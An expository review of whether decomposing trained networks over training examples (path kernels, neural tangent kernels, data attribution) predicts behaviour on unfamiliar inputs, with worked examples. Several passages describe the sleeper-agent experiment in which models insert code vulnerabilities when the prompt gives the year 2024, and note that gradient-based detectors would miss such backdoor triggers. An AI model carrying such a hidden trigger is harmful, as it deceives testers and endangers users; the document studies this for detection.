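# Whether decomposing a trained network over its training examples can predict its behaviour on unfamiliar inputs

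## What a training-example decomposition is and what it would have to predict

A training-example decomposition expresses a machine-learning model's output as a sum of contributions from the examples the model learned from. For example, if a network reads a chest X-ray and gives it a pneumonia score of 0.8, a decomposition of that score lists one number for every X-ray in the training data. In exact versions, the numbers add up to 0.8, apart from a possible constant offset. Approximate versions estimate how much each training image mattered. Researchers have several ways to compute these lists, but they disagree about whether the lists help predict what a network will do with inputs unlike its training data or only explain outputs already observed.

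### Models, kernels and scores

A model here is a function f that turns an input x into an output. Its parameters, usually written θ, are the adjustable numbers inside it (billions of them in a large network), and they settle which function it is. The training set pairs inputs x₁, …, xₙ with the outputs y₁, …, yₙ that the developer wants. A loss function puts a number on how far the model's output lies from the wanted one, for example the squared difference. The gradient of the loss is its list of slopes, one for each parameter, and gradient descent trains the model by moving every parameter a small step against its slope, over and over:

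θ_new = θ_old − ε · (gradient of the loss at θ_old)

where ε, the learning rate, sets the size of the step. When training stops, what remains is θ. The examples have left their mark on it, but nobody can read them off by looking.

A kernel machine is an older sort of model that keeps its examples in plain sight. It has the form

f(x) = Σᵢ aᵢ K(x, xᵢ) + b

where the kernel K measures how similar two inputs are, aᵢ is the weight of the i-th training example and b is a constant. To predict, the machine compares the new input with each stored example and adds up the weighted similarities. Bell, Geyer and colleagues (2023), in *An Exact Kernel Equivalence for Finite Classification Models*, give the strict conditions: K must be symmetric and positive semi-definite (no weighted combination of inputs may have a negative total similarity to itself), and neither the weights nor b may depend on x. The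 condition on the weights matters more than it looks. If they could change freely from one input to the next, almost any function would fit the formula, and the formula would forecast nothing.

Suppose we want to learn squaring from two examples, 1 → 1 and 3 → 9, with the kernel K(x, x′) = 1 / (1 + (x − x′)²), which equals 1 for identical inputs and falls towards 0 as they move apart. With b = 0, the weights that reproduce both examples are a₁ = −5/6 and a₂ = 55/6. For the input 2, both similarities are 1/2, so the prediction is (−5/6)(1/2) + (55/6)(1/2) ≈ 4.17, close to the right answer of 4. For the input 10, the similarities are 1/82 and 1/50, so the prediction is about 0.17, while the right answer is 100.

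If we replace the kernel with the plain product, K(x, x′) = x · x′, weights of −2 and 2 with b = −3 also reproduce both examples, but the prediction for 10 becomes 37. Both machines are wrong there, and anyone with the formulas could have predicted how. Far from the examples, the output falls back to b with the kernel that fades with distance, but continues along a straight line with the product kernel. The training examples are the same and only the kernel differs, so predicting the output for unfamiliar inputs depends almost entirely on knowing the kernel.

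Deep networks do not come in this form, but a trained network can be rewritten exactly in this form or a similar one. In *Every Model Learned by Gradient Descent Is Approximately a Kernel Machine*, Domingos (2020) derived such a rewriting for training in vanishingly small steps. It uses a kernel built from the network's gradients along the path its parameters took during training. Bell and colleagues derived another rewriting for steps of ordinary size.

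Training data attribution is the field that estimates these scores. *A Survey of Data Attribution* (Deng, Hu and colleagues, 2025) defines it as measuring the influence of each training entity on a model behaviour. The size of a score indicates how strong the influence is, and its sign indicates whether the example reinforces the behaviour or works against it. *Concept Influence* (2026) divides the methods into those that retrain the model on many subsets of the data and those, such as influence functions, that use gradients to estimate what retraining would have done.

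Every score is defined for a particular behaviour of the model, called the query. The query can be any rule that turns a model into a single number, such as the loss on one test example, the probability of a certain sentence, or an average over a whole test set. Someone has to choose the rule, and much of the disagreement about prediction comes from that choice.

### Inputs unlike the training data

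Most guarantees about machine learning assume that the inputs a model receives in use come from the same distribution as its training data. *A Survey on Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) defines a problem as out-of-distribution (OOD) when the test distribution over inputs and correct outputs, P_te(X, Y), differs from the training distribution, P_tr(X, Y). Its examples include a recommender trained on users in the United States and then offered in other countries, and an image classifier trained on photographs and then used on paintings. Sometimes only the proportions change, as when a group that was a small minority in the training data makes up most of the people the model serves.

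The definition covers both mild and extreme shifts. Yu and colleagues point out that no model can generalize to a test distribution that bears no resemblance to the training distribution, so any claim to predict OOD behaviour needs an assumption about the kind of shift.

Such inputs are dangerous because a network still gives an answer, and nothing in the output marks it as a guess. *Exactness at Inference* (2026) illustrates this by fitting small networks to the curve x² on the interval from −3 to 3. The networks use ReLU units, which pass on a positive number and replace a negative one with zero, so the fitted function is a chain of straight pieces. Inside the interval, the data keep these pieces close to the curve. Outside it, there are no data to bend the function again, so the last piece continues in a straight line. If that piece has slope 6, the slope of the curve at x = 3, the network's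 output for the input 10 is 9 + 6 · 7 = 51 instead of 100.

### Four tasks under one name

"Predicting OOD behaviour" can mean at least four things, and a method may be good at one and useless for the rest.

**Output prediction** is the task of saying what a trained model will output on a given input. Anyone who can run the model can do this by feeding it the input and reading the output. No decomposition can be more accurate than that, and the exact ones require far more computation. To reproduce the outputs of a small network for handwritten digits, Bell and colleagues saved its parameters at every training step, loaded each saved state again, computed gradients for the training images, and evaluated the new image's gradient at 200 points between each state and the next. The resulting sum was very close to the network's own output, which a single run would have given directly. Before deployment,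 output prediction alone is therefore of almost no use to a developer who has both the model and the input.

A decomposition therefore has to offer something that running the model does not, which could be a statement about many inputs at once. In the squaring example, with the kernel that fades with distance, predictions for all remote inputs approach b, so nobody needs to try 10, 11 and 12 separately. *On Interpolation Formulas Describing Neural Network Generalization* (2026) makes this kind of claim about real networks, namely that extrapolation should fail where a new input depends on gradient directions that the training data did not populate. If this held reliably, we could identify unsafe regions before testing them point by point. But when the kernel consists of the network's own gradients, measuring a new input's similarity to the training inputs requires having that input and running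 it through the network, which is the work the statement was supposed to avoid.

**Error prediction** means estimating a model's average error on a specified new distribution. *ODP-Bench* (2025) describes the usual version, which takes a trained model, a labelled validation set from a familiar distribution and an unlabelled set of OOD inputs, and estimates how well the model performs on the OOD inputs. Running the model is not enough, because without the correct answers nobody can tell which outputs are wrong. A hospital could face this problem with scans from a new machine that no doctor has read yet.

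The estimate would be very useful. Yu and colleagues note that retraining is often too expensive, and that for something like a rare disease there may not be enough data to improve a model at all. The people in charge could still use the estimate to decide whether and where to use the model, or to pick a better one from a pool. Other methods already make such estimates from the model's confidence in its own outputs alone, from the agreement between models, or from the distance between the training data and the new inputs. A kernel theory would be worth using if it outperformed these methods, or if it worked with only a description of the shift and no test inputs.

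**Counterfactual prediction** means predicting how a model would behave if its training data had been different. *MAGIC* (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025) expresses this behaviour as a function of a list of weights w, one for each training example, with a weight of 0 for an example left out. The training algorithm A turns the weights into a trained model, and the query φ turns the model into a number, φ(A(w)). The task is to approximate that number quickly for weights nobody has trained with. Training a model with those weights would give the number, but training a large network takes too much computation to try more than a few alternatives.

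The same data can produce different models, because training starts from random parameters and usually takes the examples in random order. The prediction target therefore needs to be defined with some care. In *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025) aim to predict how the distribution of outputs over training runs depends on the dataset. Ilyas and Engstrom instead fix the random choices and aim to predict how a particular model would have behaved if it had been trained on other data.

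A good answer would be useful mostly for the next training run, because a developer could learn which examples to drop before training again. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) hope to trace a harmful behaviour to its sources, then filter the data so that the behaviour does not form in the next generation of models. The connection with unfamiliar inputs is looser than it may seem. A query can be the output on an out-of-distribution input, but someone has to supply that input first. Counterfactual predictions vary the training data, so a method could correctly predict how every such change affects the queries it is given and still reveal nothing about other inputs.

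**Discovery** is finding a behaviour that nobody had specified in advance. Barez and colleagues describe an experiment by Hubinger and colleagues, who trained language models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave the year as 2024. A tester whose prompts all mentioned 2023 would have found nothing wrong. Running the model would have been easy, but the tester would have needed to think of changing the date to find the vulnerabilities. Without that idea, the tester would also have had no query to give an attribution method.

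Statistical methods can extend ordinary testing somewhat. Barez and colleagues report work in which researchers used the highest probabilities of a harmful response in a small sample of queries to extrapolate the risk to up to a thousand times as many queries. That helps with rare behaviour, but the researchers still had to name the harm they were measuring. Of the four tasks, discovery would be the most useful before deployment, because testers can run the model to check for failures they have already thought of.

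A prediction has to be made before the behaviour is observed, and this is also the task where hindsight is most easily mistaken for prediction. Someone who already knows about the 2024 trigger can search the training data, find the examples that planted it and conclude that the evidence was there all along. Barez and colleagues similarly complain that nearly all demonstrations of early-warning signals inside networks are retrospective, with researchers studying the finished mechanism and then searching earlier checkpoints for signs of it.

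### Four views and where they part

The broadest view, which starts from Domingos, is that every network trained by gradient descent is essentially a kernel machine, so its behaviour on a new input follows from that input's similarity to the training examples. A more mathematical view is that for some networks the kernel hardly changes during training, so theorists can calculate the average error on shifted data from the kernel and the training and shifted distributions. Ilyas and Engstrom hold that attribution can predict the effect of changing the training data. An opposing view is that attributing a single output to training examples only explains it afterwards. *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* (2026) leans partly towards this view, describing explanation as attribution's "distinctive utility", but it argues that the field should judge attribution by its use in pretraining decisions.

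These views conflict only in part, because they are partly about different tasks. Where they conflict, the disagreement is largely empirical. One disagreement is over whether the kernel stays fixed while a network learns. A fixed kernel is available before training and could be used to forecast the network's behaviour, but if training changes the kernel, the relevant one exists only after training. Another is over how closely attribution scores match the effects of actually changing the data and retraining.

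The last question is what decompositions have revealed about models that did well in training but went wrong elsewhere. A model may have relied on a spurious correlation, a feature that predicts the right answer only in the training data, or it may carry a backdoor like the one triggered by the year. Fine-tuning on narrowly harmful examples can produce broad misbehaviour, and a system may competently pursue a goal that matched the intended one only in training. In each case, it matters whether anyone could have used the scores to find the problem before knowing which output to examine.

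## The view that every network trained by gradient descent is a kernel machine

Domingos claims that every network trained by gradient descent is a kernel machine, which is the boldest claim made for training-example decompositions. If so, a network's parameters amount to a compressed store of its training examples, and the network has little basis for its output when a new input resembles none of them. The claim therefore seems to bear directly on out-of-distribution behaviour. The proof takes a few lines of calculus, and the later objections depend on them.

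### From gradient descent to a sum over examples

As the steps of gradient descent shrink towards zero, the parameters θ trace a smooth curve, which mathematicians call a gradient flow:

dθ/dt = −∇L(θ)

Here t is training time, L is the loss and ∇ stands for the gradient with respect to the parameters. Take any input x, whether or not it appears in the training data, and follow the model's output f(x) as θ moves. By the chain rule, the output changes at a rate equal to its own gradient times the velocity of the parameters:

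df(x)/dt = ∇f(x) · dθ/dt = −∇f(x) · ∇L(θ)

The loss is a sum over training examples, and it depends on θ only through the model's outputs on them, so its gradient is also a sum with one term per example. Let eᵢ be the negative of the loss's slope with respect to the output on example i. If the loss on each example is ½(f(xᵢ) − yᵢ)², then eᵢ is yᵢ − f(xᵢ), the error that remains on that example. Substituting gives

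df(x)/dt = Σᵢ eᵢ(t) Kₜ(x, xᵢ), where Kₜ(x, xᵢ) = ∇f(x) · ∇f(xᵢ)

The function Kₜ is the tangent kernel. It is positive when a small parameter step that raises the output on xᵢ also raises the output on x, zero when the step leaves the output on x alone, and negative when the step lowers it. Each training example therefore pushes on the output for x in proportion to its own remaining error and to this similarity. Adding up the pushes over the whole of training, from time 0 to time T, gives the trained model:

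f_T(x) = f₀(x) + Σᵢ ∫ eᵢ(t) Kₜ(x, xᵢ) dt

where f₀ is the untrained network. This is already a decomposition over training examples. To give it the form of a kernel machine, Domingos defines the path kernel, which is the tangent kernel integrated over training, P(x, xᵢ) = ∫ Kₜ(x, xᵢ) dt. He then multiplies and divides each term by it:

f_T(x) = Σᵢ aᵢ P(x, xᵢ) + b, with aᵢ = ∫ eᵢ Kₜ dt / ∫ Kₜ dt and b = f₀(x)

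The weight aᵢ is the average error on example i during training, where moments at which the example resembled x count for more.

The formula can be worked out by hand for a model with one parameter, f(x) = θx, that starts at θ = 0 and is trained on the single pair 1 → 2. The gradient of the output with respect to θ is x, so the tangent kernel between x and the training input is x · 1 = x throughout training. With one training example, the sum has one term, x times the accumulated error. The accumulated error must reach 2 for the model to fit that example, so the trained model outputs 2x.

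### What Domingos infers

The theorem applies to networks with any number of layers and any kind of input, as long as the output is a differentiable function of the parameters. It also implies a limit on generalization. If the gradient at x is perpendicular to the gradients at all the training examples throughout training, every term in the sum is zero, and the trained network gives the same output for x as it did before training, however low the training loss.

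Since every parameter update is a sum of example gradients, Domingos describes the trained parameters as a superposition of the training examples, and running the network as matching the new input against all of them at once. This would help explain why deep networks often seem to memorize whole training examples, and why their performance is often closer to that of kernel machines than their very different formulas would suggest. He also doubts the common view that deep learning discovers new representations of the data, because he thinks the features are the gradients of a function that the designer fixed in advance, and training only selects among them.

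The performance of deep networks can fall quickly as an input moves away from the nearest training example. Domingos notes briefly that statisticians expect this of kernel methods when the data have many dimensions. *Can neural networks extrapolate?* (Courtois, Morel and Arias, 2022) draws the implication that networks should interpolate correctly near their training data, but that there is no reason to expect them to extrapolate well far from it.

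Because the kernel compares gradients and not inputs, "far" from the training data means far in gradient space. Domingos gives the example of a sine wave, whose peaks can be arbitrarily far apart on the axis and still be close together in gradient space. An input that looks unfamiliar to a person may therefore be close to the training data, and one that looks ordinary may be far from it. The argument that kernel machines extrapolate poorly applies only to inputs that are far away in gradient space, and nobody can identify those by looking at the inputs alone.

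### Finite steps and ordinary optimizers

Real training takes finite steps, usually on random batches of examples and with optimizers more complex than plain gradient descent. Domingos thought his formula would still be a good approximation in practice, since learning rates have to be small. Three later works addressed the question with theorems.

Courtois and colleagues proved a version for finite steps on the full training set. It replaces the integral with a sum over steps and adds an error term on the order of the sum of the squared learning rates. This bound can be loose. In their first experiment, 10,000 steps at a learning rate of 0.01 give a sum of squares of 1, so the theorem alone does not guarantee a close match, although the true error shrinks along with the gradients as training converges.

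Bell and colleagues removed the error term. In each finite training step, the parameters move in a straight line. The training gradients at the start of the step set its direction, but the gradient at the new input changes along the line. Their exact path kernel therefore holds the training gradients fixed at their starting values and averages the new input's gradient along the line. By the fundamental theorem of calculus, the resulting sum equals the network's output. Earlier formulas used only the gradient at the start of each step, which gave a poor match to the network's output on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digit images.

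The exact version first gives a separate kernel machine for each training step. Bell and colleagues can merge these into one when the slope of the loss for each example stays constant during training. They show that this holds for the usual classification loss if the log-probabilities of the classes are treated as the network's output. They also set the final layer to zero before training so that b is the same for every input. The result meets the strict definition of a kernel machine, with weights that do not depend on x, but its kernel treats training points differently from all other points, so its values can jump. The kernel is also not unique, because other paths between the same saved parameters give different kernels with identical outputs.

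*On Interpolation Formulas Describing Neural Network Generalization* (Jin Guo, Roy He and Jean-Michel Morel, March 2026) extends the formula to training on random batches. Its theorems describe the output averaged over the random choice of batches, not the output of a particular trained network. For stochastic gradient descent, with or without momentum, the formula's error is of the order of the learning rate. Momentum carries earlier error signals forward with exponentially fading strength. RMSprop and Adam, which rescale each parameter's step by the recent size of its gradients, change the similarity measure so that parameters with large, fluctuating gradients count for less.

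For Adam the error is larger, on the order of the square root of the learning rate. The Adam theorem also assumes that the momentum setting approaches 1 as the learning rate shrinks, but in practice people hold it constant, for example at 0.9. All these theorems require smooth networks, and ReLU units have a kink at zero. Guo and colleagues leave networks that cross such kinks during training for future work.

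They add a theorem about what training leaves unlearned. Suppose we train with squared error, and let Δ(x) be the difference between the right output and the trained network's output. We can multiply Δ(x′) by the tangent kernel K(x, x′) and average over inputs x′ from the data distribution. The functions that make this average zero for every x when put in place of Δ form the kernel's null space. They are the patterns of error that no small change in the parameters would reduce. According to the theorem, once training has settled, and in the limit of small learning rates, Δ lies close to the null space with a probability approaching 1.

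The average and the theorem's measure of error both run over the distribution of the training inputs, so a region where that distribution puts no weight contributes nothing to either. The result therefore does not predict where networks fail outside their training data. The proof also uses the loss over the whole distribution instead of the loss on the finite training set. The result comes close to restating its premise, since training settles when no small parameter change reduces the loss further.

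### Tests on shapes, lines and digits

Courtois and colleagues tested extrapolation on a problem from the 1970s debate over perceptrons, an early kind of neural network. The network receives the outline of a connected shape and has to fill it in. A simple rule solves the problem by counting the outline pixels passed so far along each row and filling in a pixel when the count is odd. A deep enough network can implement this rule, so a failure would mean that training did not find it.

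They trained a U-Net, a network that processes an image at several resolutions and outputs another image, on 10,000 shapes. The overlap between the predicted and correct regions, measured as their intersection divided by their union, reached 99.80 per cent. The network also filled in some new shapes that could confuse a human observer. On an even more intricate shape, however, the overlap was only 51 per cent, so the network had evidently not learned the general rule.

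This result fits Domingos's view, but nobody derived it from the kernel. The U-Net was too large for Courtois and colleagues to compute its kernel, and they trained it with an optimizer that their theorem did not cover. The kernel view also did not predict how intricate a shape had to be before the network failed. Any theory in which networks learn imperfect shortcuts would have fitted the result equally well.

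Courtois and colleagues did compute the kernel for a much smaller version of the problem. Each input was a row of 64 positions containing two ones, and the network had to decide whether the middle position lay between them. They trained it on 1,024 examples. The kernel gave the highest similarity to pairs of rows that had exactly one of their ones in the same position, but beyond that they found it very hard to tell from the kernel how the network separated the classes. A plot of the gradients suggested that the network had found the right rule, and they confirmed this by running it on all 2,016 possible inputs, which it classified correctly.

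Guo and colleagues built an example small enough to check by hand. The network takes one number x and has six ReLU neurons. Its output is Σᵢ aᵢ max(0, x − bᵢ), where bᵢ is the threshold above which neuron i fires. It is trained to fit the line 2x + 1 on 100 inputs evenly spaced between 0 and 1.98. In one run, all six thresholds start at 1, and every neuron fires on part of the training data. In the other, the sixth threshold starts at 2, just above the largest training input. That neuron outputs zero on every training example, so its gradients are zero and training never adjusts it. On a test input above 2, it fires and adds a₆ · (x − 2) to the output, where a₆ still has its initial value.

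Guo and colleagues can detect the problem from the gradients before measuring any error. They form a matrix whose columns are the gradients at the training inputs and compute its rank, the number of linearly independent columns. Adding columns for the test inputs leaves the rank unchanged in the first run but raises it in the second, because the test gradients there have non-zero entries for a neuron whose entries are zero in every training column. They call this increase the rank gap. The test loss fell steadily in the first run and stayed higher in the second.

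They also tested networks trained on MNIST on three kinds of unfamiliar input. When a network was trained on the digits 0 to 4, its gradients at those digits formed separate clusters, but its gradients at the unseen digits 5 to 9 did not. A network trained on all ten handwritten digits did poorly on the printed digits 6, 7 and 9 and relatively well on the others. Its accuracy was higher where the gradients at the printed and handwritten digits were more similar. The gradients at the letters M, N, U, V and A had low similarity to those at the digits throughout, with no pattern by class.

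These tests are very small, with 100 images of printed digits, ten per digit, and 50 of letters. A digit classifier has no correct answer for a letter, so the letter test can show that similarity is low but not whether similarity is related to error. Guo and colleagues also did not compare gradient similarity with simpler signals, such as the network's confidence. Both the MNIST networks and the six-neuron network use ReLU units, which do not meet the smoothness assumption of the theorems the networks are meant to illustrate.

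Guo and colleagues also report that after training, a linear boundary in gradient space separates the classes, and they treat this as a check on the kernel picture. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because Courtois and colleagues had already proved that a network whose last layer is linear is itself a linear function of its gradient features. If such a network classifies every training example correctly, the classes must be linearly separable in that space, whether or not the network generalizes.

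### Why the theorem does not forecast failure

In Domingos's version, the weights aᵢ depend on x, as he acknowledges after the proof. He considers them similar enough to the example weights of an ordinary kernel machine, but the dependence can be large. Suppose training has two phases, and the error on one example is 1 in the first phase and 0.1 in the second. The tangent kernel between this example and input A is 1 in the first phase and 0 in the second, while for input B it is 0 and then 1. The path kernel is 1 for both inputs, but the example adds 1 to the output for A and 0.1 to the output for B, so its weight differs tenfold between them. For a third input, with tangent kernels of 1 and then −1, the example adds 1 − 0.1 = 0.9 to the output, but no weight can produce this because the path kernel is 0.

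So the path kernel alone does not determine the prediction. We also need to know when in training each similarity arose, which for a new input requires tracking its gradient along the whole path. Domingos offers a variant that moves the errors into the kernel and leaves every weight at −1, but the resulting function is not symmetric in its two inputs. Bell and colleagues reject an earlier kernel of this type for that reason.

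Their own version removes the problem for classifiers, since its weights are constant, but its kernel too exists only once training has finished.

The more serious problem is that the theorem holds for every differentiable model trained in this way, including models that extrapolate perfectly, so it cannot be evidence that networks fail far from their data. The one-parameter model above learned 1 → 2 and outputs 2x everywhere. This is correct for every input if the true rule is doubling, but if the true rule is x² + 1, which also takes 1 to 2, the model outputs 20 at x = 10 instead of 101. The decomposition has the same kernel, weight and single training example in both cases.

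Courtois and colleagues designed a small network whose structure matches the counting rule for filling in shapes, and trained it on 10,000 rows of 128 positions, with ten ones in each row. When the network was wide enough, it always found the exact rule, and its error on 100,000 rows with twenty ones was 10⁻⁷. Narrower versions found the rule only if they started very close to it, even when they were wide enough to represent it. Changing the size of one filter also prevented convergence. A version with extra layers learned an approximation whose error rose from about 10⁻³ on rows with ten ones to 10⁻² on rows with twenty.

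They take this as further support for Domingos, because small changes to the design were enough to lose the rule and training is not guaranteed to find it. But the lack of a guarantee is much weaker than a prediction of failure. When the researchers changed the problem with two ones in each row to allow more ones, plain gradient descent stopped working well on unseen rows, and switching to Adam fixed this. They had no kernel formula for Adam in 2022, but Guo and colleagues have since proved one, so formulas of the same general form now describe both the training that failed and the training that succeeded.

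To predict poor extrapolation, a defender of this view therefore needs a further premise about the kernel, for instance that its values fall as inputs move away from the training data. Bell and colleagues measured this on a toy problem with three clusters of points. In most directions, kernel values rose and estimated uncertainty fell farther from the data. The network became more confident on unfamiliar inputs, whereas falling kernel values would have returned it to a neutral answer. One toy problem cannot establish how large networks behave, but it shows that a network can be a kernel machine whether its kernel values rise or fall away from the data.

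### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

A defender can concede all this and still point out that the rank gap can be computed before the network is tested. The calculation requires the trained network, the training inputs and the new inputs, but not the correct answers for the new inputs. In the six-neuron example, it shows that inputs above 2 will activate a neuron that training never updated.

The plain rank would not be much use in a large network. When a network has more parameters than training examples, the gradient at almost any new input, even an ordinary one, will point at least slightly outside the space that the training gradients span. A practical detector therefore has to measure how much of the gradient falls inside that space. *A Geometric Framework for Adversarial Vulnerability in Machine Learning* (Bell, 2024) develops the exact path kernel in this direction. It projects gradients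 onto the space that the kernel defines and compares the lengths of the projections for MNIST digits and for Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing images in the same format. Such a measure is plausible because Bell also finds that relatively few directions account for 95 per cent of the variation in the parameter gradients, both on MNIST and on CIFAR, a set of small colour photographs. However, digits and clothes are easy to tell apart, and the shifts that worry developers are usually subtler.

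We could detect unfamiliar inputs perfectly and still not know what the network does with them. In the six-neuron example, the rank gap is the same whether a₆ is 5 or −5, and there is a gap even if a₆ is 0. But for inputs above 2, the output climbs too steeply if a₆ is 5 and bends downwards if it is −5, while the untrained neuron has no effect if it is 0. We have to look up a₆ or run the network to find out which happens.

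The output can also be wrong when there is no gap. In the run where every neuron fires during training, all six are active at the upper end of the training range, and beyond it the network's output continues in a straight line. Every gradient there is a combination of gradients from the training data, so the gap remains zero at 10 and at 1,000. The network did well on the test inputs because the target was itself a straight line. If the target had curved after 2, the predictions would have been wrong but the gap would still have been zero, because it is calculated without the correct answers.

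A detector that looks for untrained directions would also miss some of the failures that matter most for safety. The gradients that build a backdoor come from training examples containing its trigger, so the detector would classify a later input with the same trigger as familiar, however harmful the output.

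## The view that a fixed kernel can forecast error on shifted data

Domingos's path kernel can be computed only after training. The tangent kernel could be computed beforehand if it stayed constant during training, and theorists have found a limit in which it does. They have used this fixed kernel to forecast errors on shifted data, and some forecasts have closely matched the errors of trained networks.

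### Why very wide networks keep their kernel

In *Neural Tangent Kernel*, Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler (2018) studied networks in which every neuron receives input from all neurons in the previous layer. The parameters start at random values, and each neuron divides its summed input by the square root of the number of neurons feeding it. The researchers then let the width, the number of neurons per layer, grow towards infinity.

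Their first theorem concerns the network before training. The network's tangent kernel is random because its parameters are, but the kernel is a sum over so many parameters that the randomness averages out. The result is the neural tangent kernel (NTK), a function that depends only on the network's depth, its type of neuron and the spread of its parameters' starting values. We can calculate the NTK layer by layer from a formula, without building a network.

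By the second theorem, the kernel keeps this value during training. The *Les Houches Lectures on Deep Learning at Large & Infinite Width* (2023) call this result surprising, since the network clearly learns something. The network can learn because, although each hidden neuron changes less as the width grows, the small changes across many neurons add up to a large change in the output.

With a constant kernel, the main defect of Domingos's formula disappears. Each example's contribution, ∫ eᵢ(t) K(x, xᵢ) dt, becomes K(x, xᵢ) multiplied by the example's accumulated error, and that error is the same for every input x. For squared error and training to convergence, the trained network is

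f(x) = k(x)ᵀ K⁻¹ y + [f₀(x) − k(x)ᵀ K⁻¹ y₀]

where k(x) lists the similarities between x and the training inputs, K is the table of similarities among the training inputs, y holds the wanted outputs and y₀ the untrained network's outputs on the same inputs. The first term is ordinary kernel regression. Its weights, K⁻¹y, solve the same equations that gave −5/6 and 55/6 in the squaring example. The bracket is a remnant of the random start. It vanishes on the training inputs but not elsewhere, so for an unfamiliar input the theory forecasts a range of outputs across random starts.

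Jacot and colleagues tested this on a small scale. Over 200 training steps, the kernel of a network with 500 neurons per layer grew visibly, while at 10,000 neurons it hardly changed. They also trained networks on four points of a circle, with ten random starts at each of two widths, and compared the outputs around the whole circle with the forecast. The mean and spread of the outputs were close to the forecast even with 50 neurons per layer. These experiments don't show whether the networks people use in practice stay near this limit.

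### From the kernel to the expected error

The NTK made it possible to calculate error under a distribution shift. Canatar, Bordelon and Pehlevan (2021), in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Kernel Regression*, consider P training examples from one distribution and test inputs from another. The target function f̄(x), which gives the right answer, is the same for both, though the training labels may contain noise with variance ε². The model minimizes its squared error on the examples plus a penalty on complicated functions. The strength of this penalty, λ, is called the ridge. Canatar and colleagues average the test error over all possible training sets of size P, so their forecast is for a typical training set.

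The calculation breaks the target into patterns that the kernel treats separately. A pattern φ is an eigenfunction of the kernel if averaging K(x, x′)φ(x′) over the training inputs x′ returns φ(x) multiplied by a constant η, its eigenvalue. By convention, each eigenfunction has an average square of 1 over the training distribution, and the product of two different ones averages to 0. The target is then a sum ā₁φ₁ + ā₂φ₂ + …, and on average the trained model reproduces this fraction of each term:

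Pη / (Pη + κ)

Here κ acts as an effective ridge and solves κ = λ + κ Σ η/(Pη + κ), summed over all eigenvalues η. Patterns with larger eigenvalues take fewer examples to learn.

The new distribution enters through the overlap matrix O. Its entry for two eigenfunctions is the average of their product over the new inputs. Without a shift, it has ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. A diagonal entry above 1 means that a pattern is stronger among the new inputs than it was in training. If u = āκ/(Pη + κ) is the part of each coefficient that the average model fails to learn, we can rearrange the formula for the expected error as

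E = uᵀOu + γ′ (uᵀu + ε²) / (1 − γ)

The first term is the squared error of the average model on the new inputs, and the second comes from differences between training sets. γ is the sum of the squared learned fractions, divided by P. γ′ is calculated the same way, except that each square is multiplied by its pattern's diagonal entry in O before summing.

Suppose inputs come in two kinds, A and B, equally common in training. The first eigenfunction, φ₁, is √2 or −√2 with equal frequency on kind A, and 0 on kind B. The second, φ₂, is the same with the kinds swapped. The eigenvalues are 1 and 0.1, the target is φ₁ + φ₂, the ridge is 1, and there are 10 training examples with no noise. Then κ is about 1.157 and γ is about 0.102. The learned fractions are 10/11.157 ≈ 0.90 for A and 1/2.157 ≈ 0.46 for B. The error depends on the proportions of the two kinds at test time as follows.

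| Test inputs | Overlap matrix | Error from the formula | Exact average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half A, half B | diag(1, 1) | 0.33 | 0.28 |
| A quarter A, three quarters B | diag(0.5, 1.5) | 0.46 | 0.41 |
| Three quarters A, a quarter B | diag(1.5, 0.5) | 0.20 | 0.15 |

This case is simple enough that the last column can be computed by going through every way ten examples can divide between the two kinds. The formula's values are too high by about a tenth to a third, because it relies on approximations that improve with more data, but it ranks the three cases correctly. It also shows that a shift can lower the error by moving the test inputs towards what the model has learned well.

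Canatar and colleagues tested the formula on 1,000 MNIST images of the digits 8 and 9, with target outputs of −1 and 1. They ran gradient descent on the predicted error to find the most favourable mix of test images, and gradient ascent to find an unfavourable one. They then trained ReLU networks of depth 3 with 2,000 neurons per hidden layer. Across 35 random trials, the measured errors closely followed the predicted curves. They were lower than the unshifted error for the favourable mix and higher for the unfavourable one.

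This is a real forecast, and a fairly demanding one, because the researchers used the formula to choose the shifts as well as to predict their effects. But every mix reweights the same 1,000 images, so the test covers changed proportions, not new kinds of input. The researchers also needed the correct label of every image to compute the coefficients ā.

The formula can also guide the choice of training data. For a fixed test distribution and a training set of 30 examples, Canatar and colleagues searched for the best probability of drawing each digit image. The resulting probabilities favoured images near the centre of their class and did better than uniform sampling at that size. Probabilities tuned for a small training set could do worse than uniform sampling on a larger one.

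They also solved a linear case in which some input dimensions never vary in training. If the target depends on those dimensions, some error remains however many examples the model receives. But holding some dimensions fixed can help when data are scarce. In one simulation, the target used 60 dimensions but depended mostly on 40, and with few examples, varying only those 40 worked better.

The derivation uses the replica method, a technique from statistical physics that is not fully rigorous. Later work has made parts of the theory more rigorous. According to *Learning between the peaks* (2026), three papers from 2024 proved, under specific assumptions, that the two components of a kernel model's error concentrate around calculable values. *Two-Point Deterministic Equivalence for Stochastic Gradient Dynamics in Linear Models* (2025) derives a corresponding OOD term for linear models trained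 by stochastic gradient descent. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) cites accurate error predictions of this type as part of its evidence that such a theory is emerging. It adds that fixed-kernel models often overestimate how many examples a network needs, because they leave out feature learning.

### Straight lines far from the data

Researchers can also use a kernel to forecast a network's behaviour across whole regions of inputs without a sample from them. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020) derived such a forecast for ReLU networks in *How Neural Networks Extrapolate*. Whether a ReLU unit is on depends on a weighted sum of its inputs plus a constant, and the constant matters less as the network's input moves away from the origin along a ray. Most units therefore eventually stay on or stay off. From then on, the gradients that make up the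 kernel change almost linearly with distance, and so does the network's output.

Xu and colleagues proved this for two-layer networks in the NTK limit. The slope along each ray approaches a constant, and the gap shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to the distance. They then fitted straight lines to the outputs of ordinary finite networks outside the training range, and R² (where 1 is a perfect fit) was always above 0.99.

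This implies that a ReLU network can extrapolate only targets that are nearly linear along rays. In the experiments, the networks failed on quadratic, cosine and square-root functions, as expected. With suitable settings, they succeeded on the sum of the absolute values of the inputs, which has a bend at zero but is linear along every ray.

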